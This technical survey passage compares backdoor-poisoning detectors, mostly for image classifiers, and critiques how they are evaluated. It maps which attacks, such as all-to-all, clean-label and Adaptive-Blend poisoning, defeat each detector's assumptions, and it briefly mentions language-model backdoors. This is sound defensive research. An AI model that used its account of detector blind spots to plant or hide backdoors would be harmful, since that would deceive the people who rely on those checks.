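Detectors search for a side effect of the attack. Harmless fine-tuning can cause the same side effect and look like a backdoor, and a detector misses attacks that don't have the side effect. The table lists what the main detectors look for, what they need besides the training data, and what they assume. The last column names a type of attack that breaks the assumption. "Untested" marks failures that seem likely from how the method works but that its designers didn't test.

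| Detector | Signal | Access beyond the training data | Assumption | Attack that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Largest spread of representations in a class | Upper bound on the amount of poison | Poison adds more variance than any natural difference | Few poisoned samples |
| Activation clustering | Two groups of representations in a class | None | Poison forms a clear, smaller group | Few poisoned samples |
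| SPECTRE | Spread after whitening | Estimate of the amount of poison | Most of the class is clean and roughly Gaussian | Poison that outnumbers the clean samples |
| SCAn | Two groups after removing shared variation | Clean references | Few target classes stand out from the rest | All-to-all attacks |
| Beatrix | Unusual combinations of features | Clean references | The trigger disturbs how features occur together | Adaptive-Blend |
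| ABL | Very low loss early in training | Control of training | The network learns poison faster | Narcissus (untested) |
| HARVEY | Low loss in a network that has learned mainly the backdoor | Control of training | Poison has a low loss after the first run | Poison with a high initial loss (untested) |
| Telltale | Shape of the late loss trajectory | Loss records | Clean trajectories resemble each other | All-to-all attacks (untested) |
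| BaDLoss | Distance from clean loss trajectories | Loss records, 250 clean samples | The network learns poison faster or more slowly | Poison learned at a normal pace (untested) |
| SEEP | Extreme confidence, then nearby representations | Confidence records | The most confident samples are poisoned | Low poisoning rates |
| Confusion Training | Samples the network still fits after random labelling | Control of training, clean references | The trigger doesn't depend on ordinary features | Narcissus |
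| ASSET | High loss when the reference loss is low | Control of training, clean references | The data contains poison unlike the references | Source-specific attacks |
| Reverse forgetting | Confidence that survives forgetting | Control of training, clean references | The trigger doesn't depend on ordinary features | Narcissus (untested) |
| AGPD | Direction of activation gradients | A few clean images per class | The target class has unusually varied gradients | Weak clean-label attacks |
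| PSBD | Predictions that survive dropout | Clean references | The trigger is more robust than ordinary features | BAAT |
| SCR | Shared shift away from clean references | 30 clean images per class | One target class | Several target classes (untested) |
| LoRAcle | Small, aligned adapter updates | The model and clean images, but no training data | Poisoning makes the target class easier to fit | Narcissus |
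| Feature comparison in language models | Features that change after fine-tuning | Base model, a self-planted backdoor | Different backdoors change the same features | Inductive backdoors |

A better detector can't do without assumptions altogether, as Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue, because natural features can work just like triggers. ImageNet classifiers, for instance, can be led to predict "tennis ball" by a small tennis ball in a picture of something else, although nobody tampered with the data. To make precise their assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, they let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's average performance on images with feature $\phi$ after training on data that contains $k$ other images with it. The strength is the gain from one more such image:

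$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

They defend the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data by arguing that any stronger feature would make a more effective trigger, and a detector would have no reason to flag the weaker one. But unpoisoned data also has a strongest feature, so finding it doesn't prove an attack.

### Nine detectors on the same attacks

Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other detectors, including FLARE and SAM-Beatrix, on the same poisoned datasets. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) combines activations from many layers. SAM-Beatrix runs Beatrix on a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which strengthens the activations linked to the backdoor.

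In this comparison, a detector fails on an attack if its TPR is below 80%. Each cell gives the detector's average TPR, followed by the number of attacks on which it failed.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 (12 attacks) | CIFAR-100 (9 attacks) | Tiny ImageNet (9 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 74.1% / 3 | 54.8% / 5 | 53.0% / 4 |
| SCAn | 40.0% / 7 | 65.9% / 3 | 65.7% / 3 |
| Beatrix | 81.2% / 4 | 37.4% / 7 | 53.7% / 5 |
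| FLARE | 41.3% / 7 | 52.7% / 4 | 33.3% / 6 |
| AGPD | 71.2% / 4 | 43.3% / 5 | 63.9% / 3 |
| Confusion Training | 80.3% / 2 | 62.0% / 4 | 87.0% / 1 |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% / 2 | 65.6% / 3 | 66.1% / 6 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2% / 5 | 68.8% / 5 | 77.8% / 4 |
| SCR | 99.7% / 0 | 99.9% / 0 | 99.8% / 0 |

Every detector except SCR failed at least once on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, AGPD detected none of the poisoned samples from three of the four clean-label attacks, and PSBD detected 0.2% of those from BAAT. Confusion Training detected none from Adaptive-Blend or from BPP, an attack based on colour quantisation.

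Whether a detector fails depends on more than the type of attack. Confusion Training found all of BAAT's poison on CIFAR-10 and none on Tiny ImageNet. AGPD found none on CIFAR-10 and 96.8% on Tiny ImageNet, but it also flagged 37% of the clean images there. BAAT poisoned a tenth of the target class in CIFAR-10 and half of it in Tiny ImageNet, so the amount of poison may partly explain the reversal.

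SCR's designers ran these tests, and some of their results for competing methods are much worse than those from other groups. Confusion Training found none of Adaptive-Blend's poison in one of these tests, but Qi and colleagues found 96.2% with it and Gao and colleagues found 93.5%, both at a lower poisoning rate. The number of clean references may have contributed. All the detectors that need references got 30 images per class, SCR's default. That is 300 images for CIFAR-10, where Confusion Training normally uses 2,000. But Confusion Training found at least 84% of the poison with 250 images in its designers' own tests, so the number of references is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

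AGPD's false positive rate is also hard to reconcile with earlier results. It averaged 15.8% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.14% in its designers' tests. However, the comparison between detectors favoured SPECTRE, which was given the target class and the exact number of poisoned samples.

### Separation in representation space

SCAn, Beatrix, SPECTRE, SCR, Spectral Signatures, activation clustering and SEEP all look for poison in a network's representations, so they need poisoned and clean samples to differ there. Qi and colleagues point out that this difference can be faint when there is little poison, that it varies between datasets, and that attackers can design poison to weaken it.

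Adaptive-Blend is an attack of this kind. In the nine-detector comparison, SCAn didn't identify its target class on any dataset, and FLARE found at most 1% of the poisoned samples. Beatrix found 41% on CIFAR-10, 14% on CIFAR-100 and 7% on Tiny ImageNet. SCR, which first removes the ordinary variation within a class, still found at least 98.6% on all three, so poisoned samples remained different enough from clean ones for it to detect them.

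Whether poisoned samples separate from clean ones also depends on the layer. Hou and colleagues plotted representations from shallow, middle and deep layers of CIFAR-10 networks. Under an all-to-all version of BadNets, in which each poisoned image gets the label of the next class, the poisoned samples were separate in the shallow and middle layers but not in the deep ones. Under an all-to-all version of WaNet, they hardly separated in any of the layers. A detector that examines only the last hidden layer would miss differences that appear only in earlier layers.

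FLARE therefore uses many layers at once. It works in four steps:

1. For each channel in each layer, compare an image's activations with the channel's usual mean and variance, and keep the most unusual one.
2. Join these values into one long vector per image, then compress the vectors.
3. Cluster the whole dataset, ignoring the labels. If the clean images don't hold together, leave out the last layers one at a time, because these separate images by class.
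4. Divide the data into two clusters and flag the more stable one.

The stability of a cluster $C$ is

$$\kappa^C = \lambda_e^C - \lambda_s^C,$$

where $\lambda_s^C$ is the density at which the cluster first appears and $\lambda_e^C$ is the density at which it breaks into smaller ones. Poisoned images should form a tight cluster that holds together over a wide range of densities, because they share a trigger.

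FLARE needs no clean references and doesn't assume a single target class. In tests on CIFAR-10 by its designers, Hou and colleagues, it found at least 95.8% of the poison under all fifteen attacks that give each poisoned image a specific target label. But in Yang and colleagues' comparison of nine detectors, it failed on 17 of the 30 combinations of attack and dataset. The results conflict most clearly for ISSBA, which Yang and colleagues call SSBA. Hou and colleagues report TPRs near 100% at poisoning rates from 2% to 10%, while Yang and colleagues measured a TPR of 0.9% and an FPR of 49.7% at a poisoning rate of 5%. Such a high FPR suggests that the clustering divided the clean images roughly in half and that FLARE flagged the wrong cluster.

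### The pace of learning

ABL and HARVEY rely on the network learning poisoned samples faster than clean ones. Hou and colleagues tested this by measuring clean accuracy and ASR over the first ten epochs on CIFAR-10. With a single target class, the ASR of BadNets and WaNet rose quickly to nearly 100%. In the all-to-all versions, it stayed below clean accuracy. The network has to recognise an image's original class to apply an all-to-all backdoor, so it can't learn the backdoor much faster than it learns to classify clean images.

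They also tested untargeted versions, in which the attacker gives each poisoned image a random label. The success rate of these attacks was near zero in the early epochs, although most of the backdoors eventually worked.

The same paper's results, however, don't clearly rule out ABL as a defence against all-to-all attacks. ABL lowered the ASR of all seven all-to-all attacks from between 56% and 94% to about 12%, so its unlearning can still work against a backdoor that develops slowly. It did much worse against three attacks with a single target class, where the ASR remained at 79% for Blend, 65% for IAB and 85% for ISSBA. These tests don't show how many of the samples that ABL isolated were poisoned.

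Detectors that disturb the image or the network and check whether the prediction changes make a related assumption, that the network relies more on the trigger than on ordinary features. Hou and colleagues tested three such methods, which disturb either the image or the network's weights. None found more than 35% of the poisoned samples under all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10. Hou and colleagues didn't test PSBD, but its dropout test could fail for the same reason. In an all-to-all attack, the prediction for a triggered image of a frog also depends on the frog's features, which dropout may erase.

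### One target class

SCR, SCAn and AGPD look for classes that stand out from the median class, which works only if most classes are clean. All-to-all attacks break this condition, although AGPD has a fallback threshold for them.

Confusion Training does not compare classes with the median, but it still did badly against all-to-all attacks when Hou and colleagues tested it. On CIFAR-10, it found between 0.4% and 15.5% of the poisoned samples, and activation clustering found almost none. Against untargeted attacks, Confusion Training found at most 10.5% of the poisoned samples, while FLARE found between 80.5% and 100%.

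The all-to-all results contradict the 86.6% that Qi and colleagues measured with Confusion Training for a similar attack. Qi and colleagues designed Confusion Training and the other group designed a competitor, so both had an interest in the result. Both found that Confusion Training does worse when the trigger works together with ordinary features, but they disagree widely about how much.

### Poison as a minority of its class

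At the same overall poisoning rate, poisoned samples can make up a small part of the target class in one dataset and most of it in another. This matters for SPECTRE, which estimates what is normal from the bulk of the class. In the nine-detector comparison, SPECTRE's TPR and FPR imply that it removed as many images as the attacker had poisoned, all from the target class. For the Blend attack at a 1% poisoning rate, the table compares SPECTRE's TPR with the TPR expected from removing the same number of images from that class at random.

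| Dataset | Poisoned images | Clean images in the class | TPR, random removal | TPR, SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | about 5,000 | 9% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | about 500 | 50% | 20.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1,000 | about 500 | 67% | 50.8% |

On Tiny ImageNet, SPECTRE removed nearly all the clean images from the poisoned class but only half the poisoned ones, as we would expect if it treated the poisoned majority as normal. This is almost the worst possible result, since removing 1,000 images from a class with only 500 clean ones must remove at least 500 poisoned ones.

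A high TPR can also be meaningless in this situation. In CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 5%, the target class contains 2,500 poisoned images and about 500 clean ones, so removing 2,500 images from that class at random would catch about 83% of the poison. SPECTRE's TPR was between 81.7% and 82.9% under the three attacks at this rate, which Yang and colleagues count as successful detection.

But SPECTRE can still work when poisoned images equal or outnumber clean ones. It found 93% of BPP's poison on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 82% on Tiny ImageNet. AGPD found at most 1.5% of the poison under the three CIFAR-100 attacks with 2,500 poisoned images. In its designers' tests on Tiny ImageNet, however, it succeeded when poisoned images outnumbered clean ones by about 20 to 1, so something other than the ratio must have caused its failures on CIFAR-100. SCR found at least 99.4% of the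 poison under the same three CIFAR-100 attacks, which fits its use of verified references to decide which group is clean.

In one test by Hou and colleagues, a label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 seems to have poisoned the entire target class. Activation clustering and Confusion Training found none of the poisoned images, while FLARE found all of them without flagging any clean ones. Yet the retrained network's accuracy was only 84.6%, almost the same as before purification. If every image in the class was poisoned, removing them all left no examples of that class to train on.

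### Contaminated reference sets

Detectors that use references avoid some of these problems, but only if the references are clean. Zeng and colleagues showed that one poisoned reference among 100 disabled a frequency-based detector. In their tests, the AUROC of MNTD, which decides whether a whole model contains a backdoor, fell from 0.999 to 0.628 when ten of its 1,000 references were poisoned. Poisoning 30 of 1,000 images raised the attack success rate after Neural Cleanse's repair step from 18.8% to 62.7%.

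They conclude that less than 1% poison in the reference set is enough to weaken these defences dramatically. That overstates the results for the five defences as a group, because only I-BAU, the repair method, had a contamination rate below 1%. The fifth defence, which trains models on data with wrong labels, lost about nine points of accuracy when 20% of its references were mislabelled.

Zeng and colleagues found evidence that inspection by hand isn't a reliable safeguard. They hired 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies and prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% poison from a different attack. Three inspectors checked each set. They missed 10.8% of the poison when the attack changed both image and label, but over 86% when it changed only the image. They also flagged 9.1% of the clean images. For comparison, someone who flagged a tenth of the images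 at random would miss 90% of the poison.

Suppose a defender wants 30 clean airplanes from a class in which a tenth of the images are clean-label poison. If inspectors pass 86% of the poison and 91% of the clean images, the poisoned share of the images that pass is

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.86}{0.1\times 0.86 + 0.9\times 0.91} \approx 9.5\%.$$

Inspection lowers the contamination only from 10% to 9.5%, so the chance that 30 references include at least one poisoned image is still about 95%. Higher-resolution photographs might be easier to inspect than CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide, but the study didn't test this.

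### SAGE: verified poison as a reference

A defender who investigates thoroughly enough to verify that some samples are clean may also find a few poisoned ones. Detectors that use clean references usually don't use the poisoned samples, but *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses both. For CIFAR-10, its defender has 22 verified images by default: two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones from the class the attacker altered.

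A set this small can't train a classifier without overfitting, so SAGE compares images by similarity. The defender first trains a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, so that images with the same label get similar representations. This network then turns every suspect image $i$ and every verified image $j$ into a vector. With $g_j = 1$ for verified poison and $g_j = 0$ for verified clean images, the score of a suspect image is

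$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)}},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The defender removes images that score at least 0.5. The number $\tau$, which the network learns during training, determines how much the most similar references count.

Suppose $\tau$ is 13. A suspect airplane image has a similarity of 0.8 to each of the two poisoned references, 0.7 to each of the two clean airplanes and 0.3 to each of the 18 other clean images. Its score is about 0.78, so the defender removes it. If the 0.8 and 0.7 were swapped, it would score about 0.21 and the defender would keep it.

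Without any clean airplanes among the references, the same clean image would score about 0.95, because the two poisoned images would be the only references that resembled it. This may explain why the mix of references affected the test results so much. SAGE wrongly removed about 200 clean images when the references included two clean images per class, and between 1,500 and 2,200 when Han and colleagues drew the clean references at random without balancing the classes.

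SAGE assumes that poisoned images resemble each other in the representations of a network trained on other data. It never trains on the suspect data, so it doesn't depend on how quickly a network learns the poison.

The first tests used targeted clean-label attacks, which poison the training data to make the model misclassify one particular image. These attacks have no trigger, so they aren't backdoors. In each CIFAR-10 setting, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and lowered the attack success rate to at most 5%. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only 126 of 250.

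Han and colleagues then tested four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, each poisoning a tenth of the target class. Three are versions of Wicked Oddities, an attack that selects which images in the class to poison.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, SAGE | ASR, Confusion Training | ASR, FLARE | Clean accuracy, SAGE | Clean accuracy, FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 9.9% | 4.5% | 92.8% | 53.6% |
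| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 80.7% | 7.0% | 94.9% | 55.1% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 56.8% | 10.2% | 94.7% | 45.9% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 76.1% | 7.2% | 94.0% | 49.4% |

SAGE weakened all four backdoors with little loss of accuracy, but it didn't remove them. An ASR of 46% means the trigger still works almost half the time. Han and colleagues don't report how much of the backdoor poison SAGE found, so it isn't clear whether it missed many samples or whether the few it missed were enough. FLARE's low ASRs are of little use because it removed so much data that the retrained networks got about half of the test images wrong. This supports the nine-detector comparison's finding that FLARE can flag large parts of the clean data.

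Finding the two poisoned references may also take far more work than verifying 22 images. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a defender who picks images at random would have to examine about 200 to find two poisoned ones. If the defender's inspectors caught only 14% of clean-label poison, as in the study by Zeng and colleagues, they would have to examine about 1,400. They would also flag nearly 130 clean images, and the defender would need other evidence to tell which two of the flagged images were poisoned. SAGE is therefore most useful after an incident, when an investigation has already traced some poisoned samples.

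Even then, those samples must resemble the rest of the poisoned data. If several attackers contributed to the dataset, two images from one of them may reveal little about the others. Han and colleagues also don't say how the method performs if one of the supposedly clean references is poisoned. There are only two per class, so a single mistake would affect half of a class's references.

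## How detection performance is measured

A detector can do well on one measure and badly on another, so the choice of measures affects which detector looks best.

### Precision when poison is rare

TPR and FPR leave out how much of the data is poisoned, but precision depends on it. With $\rho$ for the poisoning rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\rho\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{\rho\cdot\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\rho)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

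If poison is rare and the FPR equals the poisoning rate, about half the flagged samples are clean, even if the detector flags every poisoned sample. The table applies the formula to three detectors that Yang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, with 500 of the 50,000 images poisoned. F1, in the last column, is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR.

| Detector | TPR / FPR | Poisoned images missed | Clean images flagged | Precision | F1 |
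|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 100% / 11.31% | 0 | about 5,600 | 8% | 15% |
| SCR | 98.2% / 1.02% | 9 | about 505 | 49% | 66% |
| AGPD | 70.8% / 0.00% | 146 | at most 2 | over 99% | 83% |

With a poisoning rate of 10% instead of 1%, the same TPR and FPR would give PSBD a precision of about 50%.

AGPD has the best precision and F1 of the three, but it may be the worst for removing the backdoor. It missed almost 150 poisoned images, the number Qi and colleagues needed to plant most of their CIFAR-10 backdoors. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for two other detectors, Deep k-NN and HOLMES, which have nearly perfect precision but typically find only 75–80% of the poisoned images. The paper argues that missing a poisoned image can do far more harm than flagging a few clean ones, but F1 gives both kinds of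 error equal weight.

Papers also use the same name for different measures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) defines the false positive rate as the share of *flagged* samples that are clean, which is 1 minus precision. By that definition, SCR's rate in the table would be 51% instead of 1%.

### Ranking scores and thresholds

Most detectors give each sample a score and flag the samples beyond some threshold. AUROC, here the probability that a random poisoned sample ranks as more suspicious than a random clean one, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It also doesn't depend on the poisoning rate, so it can overstate performance when poison is rare. Suppose 990 of the 49,500 clean images, or 2%, rank as more suspicious than all 500 poisoned ones, and the other clean images rank as less suspicious. The AUROC is 0.98, but no threshold gives a precision above 34%.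 Li, Chen and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.967 for PSBD on Tiny ImageNet, with a minimum of 0.907 for ISSBA. At PSBD's usual threshold and a 10% poisoning rate, fewer than a third of the images it flagged under ISSBA were poisoned.

TPR and FPR, by contrast, can hide a good ranking if the threshold is badly chosen. Li, Chen and colleagues also tested Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE on Tiny ImageNet. Under all six attacks with 10% poison, Spectral Signatures had a TPR of about 48% and SPECTRE about 52%, both with an FPR of about 50%. The paper counts all of these results as failures.

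We would expect these figures if both methods removed half of every class. The target class had 10,000 poisoned images and about 450 clean ones, so half of it is about 5,225 images. If all of those are poisoned, the TPR is 52.25%, and if they include all 450 clean ones, it is 47.75%. SPECTRE therefore seems to have removed only poisoned images from the target class, while Spectral Signatures seems to have removed all the clean ones. Their detection rates are almost the same even though SPECTRE's ranking was as good as the limit allowed and Spectral Signatures' ranking was as bad as possible.

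Some detectors set the threshold to produce a chosen FPR. *TED-LaST* (2025) aims for 5%, which it considers acceptable in practice. In a training set with 1% poison, however, an FPR of 5% limits precision to 17%. The threshold may also miss its intended FPR. Within a suspicious class, SCR flags images that score above

$$\tau = \bar s + t_{0.99,\,m-1}\,\hat\sigma\,\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{m}},$$

where $\bar s$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of $m$ clean references, and 1% of Student's t-distribution lies above $t_{0.99,\,m-1}$. With 30 references, the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the clean images in the class had normally distributed scores like those of the references, SCR would flag 1% of them. In the CIFAR-10 tests it flagged about a fifth, assuming that all its false positives were in the target class.

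### Averages that hide a complete miss

Yang and colleagues average the results over attacks, giving each attack the same weight, so a method can have a high average TPR even if it finds no poisoned samples under one attack. On Tiny ImageNet, Confusion Training has an average TPR of 87.0%. It found at least 85% of the poisoned samples under eight attacks but none under the ninth, so it would leave that backdoor intact.

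An average also depends on the mix of attacks tested. On CIFAR-10, AGPD's average TPR is 71.2%, but it is 94.3% over the eight dirty-label attacks and 25% over the four clean-label ones.

SCAn did not identify the target class under seven of the twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues count each of these cases as a TPR of zero, which gives an average of 40%. Leaving them out would raise the average to 96%. Reporting the lowest TPR over all attacks alongside the average would reveal such failures.

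### Tests on unpoisoned data

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) points out that on unpoisoned data, TPR is undefined and precision is zero if the detector flags anything. FPR is the only one of the three measures that is always defined. The paper's false positives on clean CIFAR-10 varied with the random seed, and the paper does not yet explain why, so one test on clean data may not be enough.

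Model-level detectors also need to be tested on benign models. Arazzi and Nocera ran LoRAcle on 48 benign models, and it raised a false alarm on 12 of them (25%). The rate was 8.3% on GTSRB and CIFAR-100 but 41.7% on the two datasets with ten classes. If one in a hundred downloaded models had a backdoor, and a detector with a 25% false alarm rate caught every one, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. LoRAcle's false alarms did limited harm because the unnecessary repairs lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average and by at most 4.7.

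A test without benign models can make a change look like an improvement when it actually makes the detector less useful. When Arazzi and Nocera also measured the adapters at the final layer, LoRAcle ranked the correct target class first more often. But on held-out clean models, its two probes falsely agreed about two thirds of the time, up from zero, so the final-layer measurement is off by default.

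### Purification as the practical test

The practical test of a detector is to remove the flagged samples and retrain. Yang and colleagues did this for SCR and compared the result with three controls: removing exactly the poisoned images, removing as many images from each class as SCR had but at random, and training on the original, unpoisoned data. The table shows the average ASR and the accuracy on clean images of the target class.

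| Training data | CIFAR-10, ASR | CIFAR-10, target class | CIFAR-100, ASR | CIFAR-100, target class | Tiny ImageNet, ASR | Tiny ImageNet, target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After random removal | 93.56% | 92.55% | 66.52% | 74.78% | 59.59% | 67.56% |
| After perfect removal | 1.11% | 95.26% | 0.20% | 89.89% | 1.12% | 88.22% |
| After SCR | 0.54% | 92.95% | 0.08% | 86.33% | 0.12% | 85.78% |
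| Never poisoned | – | 92.80% | – | 87.00% | – | 82.00% |

Random removal left most of the backdoors working, so SCR's success depends on which images it removes and not just on how many.

SCR's ASR is lower than that of perfect removal, probably because the retrained network predicts the target class less often after SCR discards many clean images of that class. This would lower both the ASR and the accuracy on the class, so the lower ASR isn't evidence that SCR removes backdoors better. Target-class accuracy was lower with SCR than with perfect removal by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10, 3.6 on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 on Tiny ImageNet. This loss isn't visible in overall accuracy, which stayed within 0.3 points of perfect removal on all three datasets.

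The comparison with unpoisoned data is more favourable to SCR but less reliable, because Tiny ImageNet has only 50 test images per class. Each image therefore counts for two percentage points, and the 82.00% corresponds to 41 correct answers.

Yang and colleagues don't report retraining results for the eight other detectors. PSBD found every poisoned BadNets image on CIFAR-10, so it would presumably have removed that backdoor too, despite its low precision.

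### Finding the target class by counting labels

A detector should also beat methods that need no knowledge of backdoors. For instance, at a dirty-label poisoning rate of 20% in CIFAR-10, counting labels reveals the target class because that class holds 28% of the data.

Arazzi and Nocera therefore left Spectral Signatures, activation clustering and similar methods out of their comparison. They argue that these methods don't beat label counting at this poisoning rate, and that the methods' performance comes from access to the training data rather than from their algorithms.

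The same trick works with much less poison when the original classes are exactly equal in size. With 1% poison in CIFAR-10, the target class has about 5,450 images and each of the others has about 4,950. Flagging everything in the largest class then gives a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 10%, slightly better than PSBD's result on BadNets.

On Tiny ImageNet, flagging every sample labelled as the target class would give an FPR of only 0.5%, because each class is so small. It would also find all the poison under all eight dirty-label attacks, a TPR that none of the nine detectors matched on average. But a network retrained without the flagged samples couldn't recognise the target class at all, while its overall accuracy would probably fall by less than half a point. The failure is obvious only if target-class accuracy is measured separately.

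Counting the samples in each class to find the target class fails against clean-label attacks, and it can fail when the classes already differed in size before poisoning. Tests under these conditions are therefore more informative about a detector that first looks for the target class.

### A review of 183 papers

In November 2025, Abad and colleagues published a review of how 183 papers from 2018 onwards evaluate backdoor defences. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. Most papers didn't discuss what the defence does when there is no attack, and only about 5% gave running times.

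About 65% of papers from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences report attack success rate (ASR), but only 48% and 39% report clean accuracy. Both are needed to judge a defence. In the review's own experiments on CIFAR-100 with 1% poison, a defence called AIBD looked almost perfect by ASR, which it lowered to an average of 0.1%, but the resulting networks labelled only 2.9% of clean images correctly.

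Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took over 170 days of computing time. They tested 15 or 16 defences (the paper gives both numbers) with five attacks, four architectures and three datasets. The results varied widely with the setting:

- *Dataset.* META-SIFT was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, with an ASR of at most 1% and a clean accuracy of roughly 66–80%. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was about 12%, even without an attack.
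- *Poisoning rate.* With Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-100, the ASR was 41% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 95% at 20%.
- *Chance.* In ten repetitions of one BadNets test, the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences, while clean accuracy mostly stayed stable.

The evaluation also measured how much each defence's attack success rate (ASR) varied between datasets. Three defences were very consistent, but on ImageNet two of them reduced clean accuracy almost to zero and the third failed completely. A low or consistent ASR is therefore not good evidence for a defence if the classifier no longer works.

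Abad and colleagues ran each defence with its default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably underestimated several of them. Their tests include Spectral Signatures and ABL, but none of the newer sample-level detectors such as Telltale, AGPD and SCR. Arazzi and Nocera co-wrote the review, yet their main tests of LoRAcle use a poisoning rate of 20%, which only a tenth of the reviewed papers used.

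### The same detector in different papers

*RPP* adds 86.7% to the conflicting TPRs reported for Confusion Training against Adaptive-Blend. The results for PSBD can be compared more closely because both its designers and Yang and colleagues tested it with a ResNet-18 on the same datasets. The table gives each TPR followed by the FPR, and uses the lower poisoning rate where PSBD's designers tested two.

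| Dataset and attack | Rate, PSBD's designers | Result, PSBD's designers | Rate, Yang and colleagues | Result, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ISSBA | 5% | 99.8% / 15.3% | 5% | 100% / 13.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 5% | 100% / 11.3% | 5% | 99.0% / 22.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend | 1% | 98.2% / 18.4% | 1% | 90.4% / 21.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 5% | 99.6% / 9.3% | 1% | 93.8% / 11.5% |
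| Tiny ImageNet, ISSBA | 5% | 89.0% / 21.6% | 1% | 86.7% / 3.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WaNet | 5% | 94.4% / 10.9% | 1% | 4.3% / 2.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Adaptive-Blend | 2% | 94.9% / 9.5% | 0.3% | 3.0% / 3.6% |

The two papers roughly agree on CIFAR-10, where the poisoning rates are the same. On Tiny ImageNet they agree on BadNets and ISSBA but contradict each other on WaNet and Adaptive-Blend. Several differences could contribute:

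- *Poisoning rate.* Yang and colleagues used less poison on Tiny ImageNet. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) gives the same reason for the low detection rates in its own main tests, which used much less poison than the original papers on the methods it compares. When it raised the rate to 10%, MM-BD detected 98% of WaNet attacks. But less poison can't be the whole explanation for PSBD, because it still found most of the BadNets and ISSBA poison at 1%.
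- *Attack settings.* WaNet and Adaptive-Blend both use cover samples, which weaken the link between the trigger and the target class. With less poison, that link may become too weak for predictions to survive dropout, even if the backdoor still works.
- *Training.* Li, Chen and colleagues used data augmentation (random changes to the training images) on Tiny ImageNet, because PSBD did much worse without it. Yang and colleagues may have trained differently.
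- *Threshold and dropout rate.* Yang and colleagues measured FPRs of only 2–4% under eight of their nine Tiny ImageNet attacks, well below most of the designers' results. Their version of PSBD may have chosen a different dropout rate or flagged fewer images for another reason.

The number of clean images can't explain the gap on Tiny ImageNet, because the PSBD paper used 5,000 and Yang and colleagues used 6,000 (30 per class). Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because both papers report averages over ten runs, with little variation between runs. Running both versions of PSBD on the same poisoned copy of Tiny ImageNet would show whether the gap comes from the data or the detector.
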